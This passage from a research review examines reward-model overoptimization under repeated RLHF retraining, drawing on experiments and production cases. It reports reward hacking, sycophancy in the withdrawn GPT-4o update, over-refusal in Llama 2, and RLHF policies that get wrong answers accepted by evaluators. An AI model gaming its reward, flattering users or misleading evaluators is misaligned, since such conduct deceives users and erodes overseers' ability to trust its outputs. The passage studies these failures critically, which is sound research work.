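They tested the exact weights on a toy problem in which the policy chose a point on a plane and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse as the reward model became less accurate on the policy's choices. With two rounds of reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible reward. This is clear evidence that distribution shift can cause overoptimization and that reweighting can fix it, at least when the reward model is far too simple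 for the task.

For language models, they labelled about 278,000 pairs once, using an 8-billion-parameter judge. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 responses that the policy generated, and continued from the last policy each time. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response:

| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
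|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| | Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chatbot instructions | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| | Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The largest policy used GRPO and the others used PPO. Only the first row averages several seeds. The gains were large for summarization and small for the chatbot task. In a longer run, the win rate levelled off, reaching 74.4% after three retrainings and 74.9% after four. This was similar to the levelling-off in Wolf's results, but required no new labels. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, raising the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method increased total training time by about a fifth.

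These results are weaker evidence about distribution shift than they seem, because reweighting was only one of the changes. At each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also moved the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy and reset PPO's value network, which estimates the expected score. They tested both of these changes separately, with one seed each:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
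| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Value network reset | 60.0% |
| KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the reference policy while keeping the old reward model gave about two-thirds of the total gain. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method. The reweighted reward model accounts for at most about 4 points of the gain, and results for the same method varied by 2 or 3 points between seeds.

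The weights in these runs were also nearly equal. To keep a few pairs from dominating, the researchers capped the ratio at about 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so no pair could have a weight above 1.002. A pair that had become e²⁰⁰ times less likely still had a weight of 0.82. Much stronger weights gave similar win rates, with no clear trend. No run retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the last few points might come from the fresh reward model rather than the correction.

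Wolf's variant that uses only the latest data is therefore better evidence that distribution shift matters in language models. Real labels seem important too. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that samples new outputs from the policy and labels them automatically, without consulting the judge. On summarization, it did worse than ordinary PPO for both policies they tried. Its average win rates were 57.1% and 72.8%.

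### Faults that survived retraining

Two experiments from 2026 with larger policies show that retraining does not reliably remove a fault, even one that researchers know about.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply as a clinical counsellor. The reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. The scores it gave the replies kept rising through 200 steps, while the Qwen model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Over the same period, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

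The researchers used another language model to find such habits during training and write penalties for them, which raised the final benchmark score to 3.80. They also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but this did not prevent reward hacking, and adding penalties during training still gave better results than the retrained reward model alone. This retraining targeted specific habits, unlike Wolf's rounds, but the result is consistent with Wolf's finding that some overoptimization remains after each repair.

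Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested whether repeated rounds would remove a habit they had planted. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its better responses tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, chose the version without the word in 79% of pairs with otherwise similar content. It still usually chose the Qwen model's responses containing "AI", because they were better in other ways, and the reward model learned to reward the word itself. One round of PPO raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

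They then followed Wolf's recipe for five rounds, keeping all the data and resetting the policy. The habit grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and only the fifth largely suppressed it. Suppressing the habit also slowed the improvement in win rate in that round.

The delay occurred because nearly every response after the first round contained the word, so most new pairs had it in both responses. Comparing two responses with the same fault can't teach a reward model to penalize that fault, so labels on the latest outputs are least informative about a fault once all of them have it. The new pairs could only dilute the old ones, 41% of which had the word in the preferred response alone. If none of the new pairs had that pattern, its share of all pairs would have fallen to about 14% by the fifth round.

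## When retraining the reward model reinforces its errors

The habit that Hahm and colleagues planted survived several rounds of retraining because nearly all of the policy's new responses shared it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeatedly retraining the reward model has this kind of weakness in general. The policy generates the data for the next reward model, so retraining can leave an error in place or even strengthen it. They demonstrate the problem in toy settings, but their evidence from a language model is much weaker.

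### The term that ordinary training leaves out

If a developer fully retrains the reward model after every change to the policy, each change affects the policy's future score through both the policy's responses and the next reward model's training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts only for the effect through the responses, because it treats the reward model as fixed.

Gauthier and colleagues describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will react. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. By differentiating the policy's score after retraining, they show that a policy trained with both effects in view would maximize the following reward, minus the usual KL penalty:

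effective reward(x, y) = R(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here R is the retrained reward model's score. I(x, y) is the response's influence, meaning how the reward model's parameters would shift if that response counted slightly more in training. The vector g is the direction of parameter shift that raises the policy's average score fastest. The second term, which the researchers call the parameter-steering term, is therefore positive for responses that, once labelled, would raise the policy's scores.

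An extreme case, in which the reward model can only give every response the same score, c, shows why the term can help. If the reward model is trained on numerical gold rewards with squared error, c becomes the policy's average gold reward. The policy learns nothing from ordinary training, because all responses score the same. But a response's influence on c is its gold reward minus c, and g is 1, so the effective reward is c + (gold reward − c), which equals the gold reward.

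The same holds on average for any reward model of this kind that includes an adjustable constant. After full retraining, the model's average score on the policy's responses equals their average gold reward, so a policy that maximizes the average score after retraining also maximizes average gold reward.

Comparisons don't anchor the scores in this way, so anticipating retraining isn't always safer than ignoring it. Suppose a reward model scores responses in proportion to their length, and learns the coefficient from comparisons with a reference response of length 1. If the policy's response has length 2 and wins 90% of the time, the coefficient is log 9, about 2.2, and the response scores 4.4. If the response instead has length 1.1 and wins only 60% of the time, the coefficient is 4.1 and the response scores 4.5. Training a policy to anticipate retraining would therefore favor the second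 response, even though it wins less often. Subtracting the reference's score fixes this invented example, but the formula that Gauthier and colleagues derive for comparisons doesn't subtract it.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues expect that when training drops the steering term, the policy will exploit the reward model's blind spots, and retraining the reward model on the resulting outputs will reinforce those errors. They call this *alignment collapse*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar idea in its broader hypothesis that policies and their evaluators adapt to each other and often settle on shared blind spots.

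The formula alone shows that ordinary training pursues a different objective, but not that gold reward falls. An appendix to the paper also describes a different mechanism, in which retraining corrects the overrated responses too late, because the policy has already shifted to other responses that the reward model hasn't yet learned about.

The paper's clearest proof of lasting damage concerns a very simple loop. A response is a point y in space, the reward model scores it as w · y, and a penalty of (β/2)‖y‖² takes the place of the KL penalty. Each round then goes as follows:

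1. The policy gives the best response to the current reward model, which is y = w/β.
2. The reward model learns the gold reward of that one response and adjusts its prediction.
3. The adjustment makes w longer or shorter but can't turn it, because the only data point lies in the same direction as w.

Any error in the reward model's initial direction is therefore permanent. The proof shows that a policy that starts close enough to the origin moves outwards along this line, passes the best point on it and settles beyond that point. For example, a policy might start near the origin with a reward model pointing 22 degrees off target and a gold reward that peaks at 10. With the other settings taken from the researchers' linear simulation, gold reward rises to about 6.0, then falls to about 3.9 and stays there.

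At that final point, the reward model predicts the policy's gold reward almost perfectly. It is wrong only about responses that the policy doesn't give, so more labels on the policy's outputs can't correct those errors. A developer who watched only the proxy–gold gap would see it close and might conclude that retraining had worked. Over the rounds, gold reward rises once, then falls a little each round until the policy settles and stays there.

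### Toy problems with a known gold reward

Gauthier and colleagues also simulated a loop with a small neural network as the reward model. Each response was a list of ten numbers. Its gold reward was 10 at a target point and fell with distance from that point. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 steps to raise its score from the reward model. The reward model then trained on the latest 50 responses, five of them new, with their exact gold rewards as labels.

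Standard training approached the target and then drifted away. A version corrected with an approximation of the steering term reached the target. Results were similar across five random seeds.

The correction had an unfair advantage, however, because it used the gold reward. It subtracted k × (R − gold reward) from each score, where k depends on how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. The policy was therefore maximizing

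(1 − k) · R + k · gold reward

In a similar simulation with a linear reward model and 50 dimensions, k was 1.2 at the target, so the gold reward had more weight there than the proxy did. We would expect a policy trained with that weighting to find the target, and the result is little evidence of what a developer without access to gold reward could achieve.

The variations on standard training are more informative:

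| Hidden layers of the reward model | Responses it trained on | Result of standard training |
|---|---|---|
| two of 32 units | latest 1, 50 or 500 | collapse not consistently prevented |
| two of 32 units | all so far | close to the best possible gold reward |
| two of 256 units | latest 50 | collapse largely eliminated |

Omitting the steering term is not enough to cause collapse. All of these runs omitted it, yet either a larger reward model or a complete history was enough to avoid most of the damage. A small network probably has to give up accuracy in one region to fit another, and nothing in its training preserves what it learned from responses that are no longer in the training data. Even 500 responses were only 2.5% of the 20,000 that a full run produced.

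### A small language model trained for 500 iterations

The language-model experiment ran on a laptop. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the reward model was a DeBERTa model, a type of network that reads text but does not generate it. The researchers froze everything in the reward model except its final layer. Each iteration had four steps:

1. The policy wrote eight responses, of up to 32 tokens each, to one prompt. A frozen copy of the original Llama model wrote a reference response.
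2. The standard method selected the response with the highest reward-model score. The corrected methods added an estimate of the steering term to each score before selecting.
3. The frozen Llama model acted as the judge and gave the probability that the selected response was better than the reference. The reward model's final layer learned from this comparison.
4. The policy learned to imitate the selected response.

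One corrected method used the judge's preferences to work out how far the reward model overrated each candidate. The other, called lookahead, inferred the error from the reward model's latest update, without using the judge at this step. If the update had lowered a response's score relative to the reference, lookahead treated that response as still overrated. Its estimates agreed with the judge about the direction of the error for 93% of candidates.

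After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with the judge vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Lookahead vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |
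| Correction with the judge vs lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% | 63.1% |

Lookahead is the version a developer could use, but its advantage is small. The researchers report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.057. They trained each policy only once, so the p-value doesn't reflect variation between training runs.

Even a large win over the standard method wouldn't show that the standard method made the policy worse from round to round. The paper's only curves over time come from the toy problems. For Llama, the researchers compared the final policies only with one another, not with the starting model, so the standard policy may have improved, stayed the same or declined. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all three policies scored about 49%, so the standard policy had not lost general ability relative to the corrected ones.

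The judge's scoring method makes the results even harder to interpret. The judge scored each response by how probable its words were, on average, under the original Llama model. The simulated gold reward therefore favoured text that resembled the starting model's, while the final test measured truthfulness. The correction that used the judge may have performed better mainly because it kept the policy closer to the starting model.

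### Strong convexity and the frozen reward model

The formula for the effective reward assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Otherwise, retraining might lead to several different reward models, and the influence of a response might not be well defined. Neural networks generally violate this assumption. Gauthier and colleagues checked the ten-dimensional problem at 81 points during training and found that the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point.

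They also compared the steering term from the full formula with the simpler approximation their method uses. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. This supports the approximation, but not the theory behind it, because the full formula depends on the assumption that failed.

Freezing most of the reward model brings the Llama experiment closer to the theory. Fitting only a final layer to comparisons is a form of logistic regression, whose loss is convex and becomes strongly convex with a little regularization. But the frozen layers also prevent the reward model from learning new features, much as the small network in the toy problem had limited room to represent the truth. Collapse should therefore be more likely in the Llama experiment than if the researchers had retrained the whole reward model.

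### Curators with other aims

The labels in these experiments always followed the gold standard. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied what happens when some labels don't. They started from the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, in which a model repeatedly trains on the outputs that users pick, and supposed that a rival company pays some users to pick badly.

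Let r be the honest users' reward, s the reward that guides the malicious users, and φ the malicious share. If every user chooses from a very large number of outputs, the update rule that Wei and Zhang derive implies that the average of e^r changes in one round by

(1 − φ) · Var(e^r) / average(e^r) + φ · Cov(e^r, e^s) / average(e^s)

The first term is never negative. If the two groups' tastes are positively correlated, the second term is positive too, and the model keeps improving by the honest users' standard. If their tastes are negatively correlated, whether it improves depends on which term is larger in magnitude.

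A malicious minority may only slow the improvement. In the earlier example where half of a model's outputs are good, honest users raise that share to 62.5% in one round. If a fifth of users have the opposite preference, the share still rises, but only to 57.5%.

In the experiments, however, altering a fifth of the labels was enough to reverse the trend. Wei and Zhang used image generators and a loop much like one that retrains the reward model each round. In each round, they labelled pairs of the latest images, trained a reward model on the labels, used it to select 25,000 of 50,000 images, and retrained the generator on the selection. The altered labels therefore affected every selection through the reward model. The attacker also chose which labels to flip in order to do the most damage.

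The simulated users liked aeroplanes most of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, at 10 points, and trucks least, at 1 point. An even mix of classes scores 5.5. After one round, the average was 6.4 with honest labels and between 5.5 and 5.6 under five versions of the attack. Over more rounds, the average rose steadily with honest labels and fell steadily under a targeted attack. Adding real images moved the mix of classes back towards that of the real data, but not towards what users wanted.

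Randomly flipping a fifth of the labels had no consistent effect on the average reward, which rose in one run, fell in another and fluctuated in a third. In principle, random flips shouldn't change which class wins most of its comparisons, so a reward model with enough labels should still learn the right order.

The contrast matters for language models because labellers who share a bias make errors in the same direction, which is more like a targeted attack than random noise. But the experiment can't show how strong a natural bias would have to be to have the same effect, because its reward depended only on an image's class and the attacker knew what users preferred.

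### Models that train on one another's outputs

Even honest curation can backfire when there are several models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* shows that the long-run effect of adding curated data depends on the direction in which the data push a model and on how the other model's reaction changes that push.

Suppose curated data raise a feature that users want by 0.5 and lower a second feature by 1. If the other model's outputs turn each unit of the second feature into 0.9 units of the first in the next round's training data, the wanted feature ends up changing by 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. (The paper's own two-dimensional example has a flaw. Its equations do have a balance point where curation backfires, but repeated training would move the models away from that point.)

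In an experiment with CIFAR-10, two image models had curators with different tastes: the first model's preferred warm colours and the second's preferred cool ones. Raising the curated share of the first model's data from 50% to 60% increased its reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the second model, but lowered its reward when more did. The researchers also trained two small language models, one to summarize and one to paraphrase, entirely on each other's data, and each model's reward on its own task hardly changed.

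These results apply to reward models only by analogy. A policy and a reward model also shape each other's training data, but the paper's rewards were fixed formulas, so no reward model could learn an error. The closest practical case may be a developer who trains on outputs from the model of a rival whose users want something different.

### Why some rounds improve and others get stuck

Wolf and colleagues' best variant improved over four rounds even though its proxies had about a hundredth as many parameters as the judge, so a reward model smaller than the standard it imitates doesn't have to entrench its errors. Their loop differed from the Llama experiment in both of the other respects that a developer controls. It kept every comparison and restarted the policy each round, whereas the Llama experiment discarded each comparison after training the reward model on it once and continued training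 the same policy throughout.

Gauthier and colleagues did not test a policy reset, but their linear proof suggests why one might help. The loop gets stuck because every new data point lies in the direction that the reward model already favours. A restarted policy gives more varied responses early in training, and labelling some of them can provide information about other directions. Old comparisons from the original policy provide similar information without new labels. A reset would not help if the policy returned to its old end point before any labelling.

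The quality of the new labels limits what these precautions can achieve. If labellers repeat the same mistake every round, keeping all the labels adds more examples of it, and a larger reward model may learn it more precisely. Even accurate labels can fail if they cover only what the latest policy produces. A developer can check for this by labelling some responses the policy would rarely give, such as outputs from earlier rounds or a different model, and testing whether the reward model ranks them correctly.

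## Human judgements and production training

Human judges have seen output quality rise and then fall during a single round of training, much as simulated judges have. Evidence about repeated rounds comes mostly from companies' accounts of their own models. Those models generally improved from one version to the next, but the accounts contain few measurements, and several things usually changed between versions.

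### Summaries that people compared

The clearest human measurement comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who in 2020 trained several policies with PPO against one reward model, giving each a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimization, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

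The experiment went much further than the project's final models did. One heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model, while the two final policies had divergences of 18 and 14. The distance depended strongly on the penalty. Halving its weight from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats. (Ideal optimization with normally distributed scores would give a fourfold increase.)

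The reward model in this test was also an earlier version, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. The final one was trained on about 65,000, so it might have withstood more optimization. In a separate test, Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, or 6.6 nats, using reward models from both generations and ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected samples by ROUGE than when they used any of the reward models.

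Labellers also found best-of-n and PPO summaries similar in quality at the same average reward-model score, although PPO had moved further in KL. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' later finding that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against proxy score rather than KL. Stiennon and colleagues mention the labelling result without publishing the data.

Over four rounds, the project trained reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 labels, with each set including the earlier labels, and started PPO from a supervised model each time. This is close to the method that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. But the researchers also improved their training settings and cleaned their data between rounds, and they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample, so it's unclear from these rounds how much the new labels helped.

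Labellers' standards might drift over a long project, so most batches included the same kind of comparison, between a supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. The labellers' choices on these stayed roughly constant, which makes the human data easier to trust.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning in WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used human judges to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser, first by imitating human demonstrations and then by optimizing against a reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons. With the largest model (175 billion parameters), people preferred best-of-64 to the imitation model 68% of the time, and the reinforcement learning version to the imitation model 58% of the time. These are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the Bradley–Terry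 scale. Combining the two methods did little better than best-of-64 alone.

This doesn't show that reinforcement learning had gone past its peak. Best-of-64 gets 64 attempts at each question and can visit many more websites before choosing an answer, while reinforcement learning depends on well-tuned settings. Nakano and colleagues also point out that the reward model was trained mainly on outputs from imitation learning and best-of-n, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

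The researchers had some evidence for this last explanation. A second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted human preferences well except when they had optimized with reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 reaches a distance of only 3.2 nats, so its success is weak evidence about larger distances.

### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used a second reward model as a substitute for human judges. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized policies against one model and scored the results with both. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher average scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

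The split exposes only errors that the two reward models don't share. Both learned from the same group of crowdworkers and from similar responses, and Bai and colleagues warn that the two could fail in the same way. In the correlated-error model used earlier for repeated rounds, a correlation of 0.5 between the reward models' errors would hide half of the overstatement.

In the same runs, reward was nearly linear in the square root of KL divergence, a relationship that Gao and colleagues later built on. The lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel, and Bai and colleagues suggested that developers could use this to predict a large model's reward from a small model's training run. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward at a given KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues proved a ceiling of this form, σ√(2K).

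Overoptimization had been obvious at an earlier stage of the project. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. Their scores on harmful prompts were near the top of the range in the training data, while their scores on ordinary requests were still well inside it. A policy could thus be overoptimized for one kind of prompt and underoptimized for another, which an average over all prompts would hide.

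The labelling instructions contributed to this. On harmful prompts, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful response, so the data contained little guidance on what an excellent reply looks like. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

### Five weeks of fresh labels

In the last phase of the project, Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks. Each time, they collected comparisons on outputs from the latest policies, added them to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy, rather than continuing to train the old one. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, they also collected data from several policies at once, including some from earlier rounds.

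Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained only on the older data. However, the newer models had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two more policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data:

| Policy | Comparisons used to train its reward model |
|---|---|
| Original data only | about 44,000, on outputs from the initial model |
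| Mixed data | about 15,000 each on outputs from the initial model, best-of-n (usually best-of-16) and the weekly policies |

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on mixed data. This comparison provides the control that Wolf and colleagues' simulation lacked. With a fixed number of labels, labelling outputs from successively better models worked better than labelling only the first model's outputs.

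The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, though. A third of the mixed data came from best-of-n, which might account for much of the gain. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the quality of the crowdworkers' work probably improved. If so, the newer labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to the policies.

Even with fresh labels, the reward model predicted a considerably larger improvement than crowdworkers reported for the final models. Much of this gap arose because the reward model scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. Overall, crowdworkers' ratings still improved significantly during training.

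Later labels were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the initial model's outputs, 70% for best-of-n and 67% for the weekly policies. People have the same difficulty. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human-written one, but about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same reinforcement learning policy. A developer may therefore need more labels in each round to make the same progress.

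### Llama 2 and the skill that one version lost

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators compared responses in weekly batches, producing about 1.4 million comparisons in total. Meta retrained its reward models as the data grew, and collected labels on the latest model's outputs before each new version. The early versions used only best-of-n distillation, and Meta added PPO near the end.

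For the third version, Meta used only samples from the second. The model improved overall but became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier ones. Meta reports that this improved the model considerably and fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

The damage carried over between rounds, but it may not be overoptimization. Meta restarted from the base model for every version, so the third version's weakness must have come from its training data, not from parameters inherited from the second. If those data included few good rhymes, the model could have lost the skill even with a perfect reward model. Meta discusses the problem as forgetting. Its remedy resembles Wolf and colleagues' practice of keeping all the data, except that they kept old comparisons for the reward model and Meta kept old winning responses for the policy.

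Meta also checked directly for overoptimization by scoring its models with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. It found no divergence between these scores and those from its own reward models, and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. But Meta's own reward models were also trained partly on public preference data, so this check could miss errors that came from that data.

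Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. The lead was largest with Meta's reward models and smaller with GPT-4, which gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, for a win rate of about 52% if ties count as half. The human raters judged different prompts, so the drop from above 60% to 52% doesn't measure the proxy–gold gap. Meta published these human ratings only for the finished models, so readers can't tell whether people would have preferred an earlier version.

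After the release, users complained that the model refused harmless requests, and some called this "too much RLHF". One well-known test asked how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method, because Meta's data guidelines determined the balance between caution and helpfulness, and the system prompt also affected the answers.

### Longer series and newer recipes

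*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers a much longer series of 15 versions of a model for conversational characters, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The last eight reached users. The developers tracked progress with live A/B tests of user engagement, human win rates and measurements of the reward models. They found that improvements accumulated while quality and safety held up, so many rounds of training on human preferences need not end in decline.

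However, engagement is itself a proxy. People may spend more time with a character that flatters them, which would appear as an improvement in an engagement test. The developers also tracked failure modes, sentiment and unnecessary refusals, which could reveal some of these problems.

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds of training that consistently improved a model that handles images and text. After each round of reinforcement learning, the developers collected the latest model's correct answers to difficult prompts and added them to the fine-tuning data for the next starting model. Verifiers checked the answers for correctness, so the result provides little evidence about learned preferences. The developers still needed extra filters to remove responses that reached the right answer but had faults such as endless repetition.

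*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the overall performance of newer models still rose and then fell within one round of training, as the models learned sentence patterns that raised their reward. According to the paper, repeated rounds can reduce this problem, but falling response diversity limits further progress. Wolf and colleagues also blamed a loss of diversity when their continuing policies failed to recover.

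Some developers now keep optimization against a learned reward short. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, puts this stage last so that the policy spends less time exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Its developers used a public reward model without collecting new labels, added a length penalty, and released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

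On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes involving memory and fresher data. The company believes the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

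OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. Thumbs-up ratings and A/B tests both measure whether users like a response at the time, so they are unlikely to detect that a model has become too eager to please.

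The incident is a good example of a proxy misleading a developer, but weak evidence about the shape of an overoptimization curve. OpenAI changed the reward instead of optimizing harder against the same one, and it published no series of checkpoints that would show a rise and a peak. The incident is also weak evidence that errors compound across updates. The update followed several others, but OpenAI doesn't say whether errors carried over from them, and it attributes the problem to changes made in this one.

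Even the role of training is uncertain. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI says it changed the system prompt on April 27 to reduce the flattery, so a difference between the prompts doesn't show that the earlier one caused it.

### A habit that outlasted its reward

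A case from OpenAI offers better evidence about several generations of models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the pattern to an optional "Nerdy" personality, trained with a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. This personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response of the others. Even so, a feedback loop in training spread the pattern to other personalities.

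OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The habit resembles the one that Hahm and colleagues planted, which persisted through several rounds of retraining. But GPT-5.5 may also have learned the habit from the faulty reward before OpenAI found the fault, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate this from what the model picked up from earlier models' outputs. The frequency of goblins also measures only one habit, not quality.

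### Why version histories are hard to interpret

Companies usually want to release every improvement they have, so developers may change the prompts, labellers, base model, training method and reward all at once between two versions, rather than one at a time as in a controlled experiment. If the new version is better, fresh comparisons may have corrected the reward model, or a larger dataset may have outweighed damage from overoptimization. Anthropic's comparison with equal amounts of data is valuable because it rules out some of these explanations.

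Most production reports also don't plot results against KL divergence, so readers can't tell how far each version moved from the original model. A series of 15 versions might involve less total optimization than one long run in a simulation. Llama 2's developers stopped each PPO run early based on results on held-out prompts, and such precautions keep released models out of the range where further optimization lowers quality.

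The published record is also biased because companies choose which checkpoints to release and which projects to describe, so a version that got worse may never appear in it. Failures tend to become public when users notice them, as they did with GPT-4o. Published histories are therefore evidence that models can improve over many rounds of training, but they can't be used to estimate how often repeated training fails.

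### When people approve of wrong answers

All these projects use human judgement as the standard that the reward model should match. But people sometimes approve of bad answers, and new labels then contain the same mistake.

An earlier summarization project, which Stiennon and colleagues built on, collected human feedback continuously during training, so the labels were always up to date. The labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the model learned to copy heavily. The labellers thought its summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers more thoroughly and monitoring agreement. Their labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of test comparisons.

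Other projects found similar weaknesses. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, even though the researchers had told them to reward honesty. WebGPT's answers came with supporting quotations to make fact-checking easier, but Nakano and colleagues warned that this rewards a model for choosing sources that labellers find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly.

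In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages, or to judge computer programs, and compared their verdicts with the correct ones. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the code had become harder to read.

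These figures are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. According to the full version of their critique, the models in the programming experiment were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not for winning human approval. People judged the programs afterwards, so even without the bugs this experiment would not show a policy learning to exploit its labellers.

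Regardless of those results, training on human judgements could raise approval while lowering accuracy. In an invented example, evaluators accept 90% of correct answers, 30% of plainly wrong ones and 70% of wrong ones that look polished. If half of a policy's answers are correct and half are plainly wrong, evaluators accept 60% of them. If training then lowers the policy's accuracy to 45% but makes all its wrong answers look polished, evaluators accept 79%.

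Retraining the reward model on these evaluators' judgements would not reveal the loss of accuracy. To detect it, a developer would need a more reliable check on at least some of the answers, such as program tests that the policy has not trained on or review by experts with enough time.
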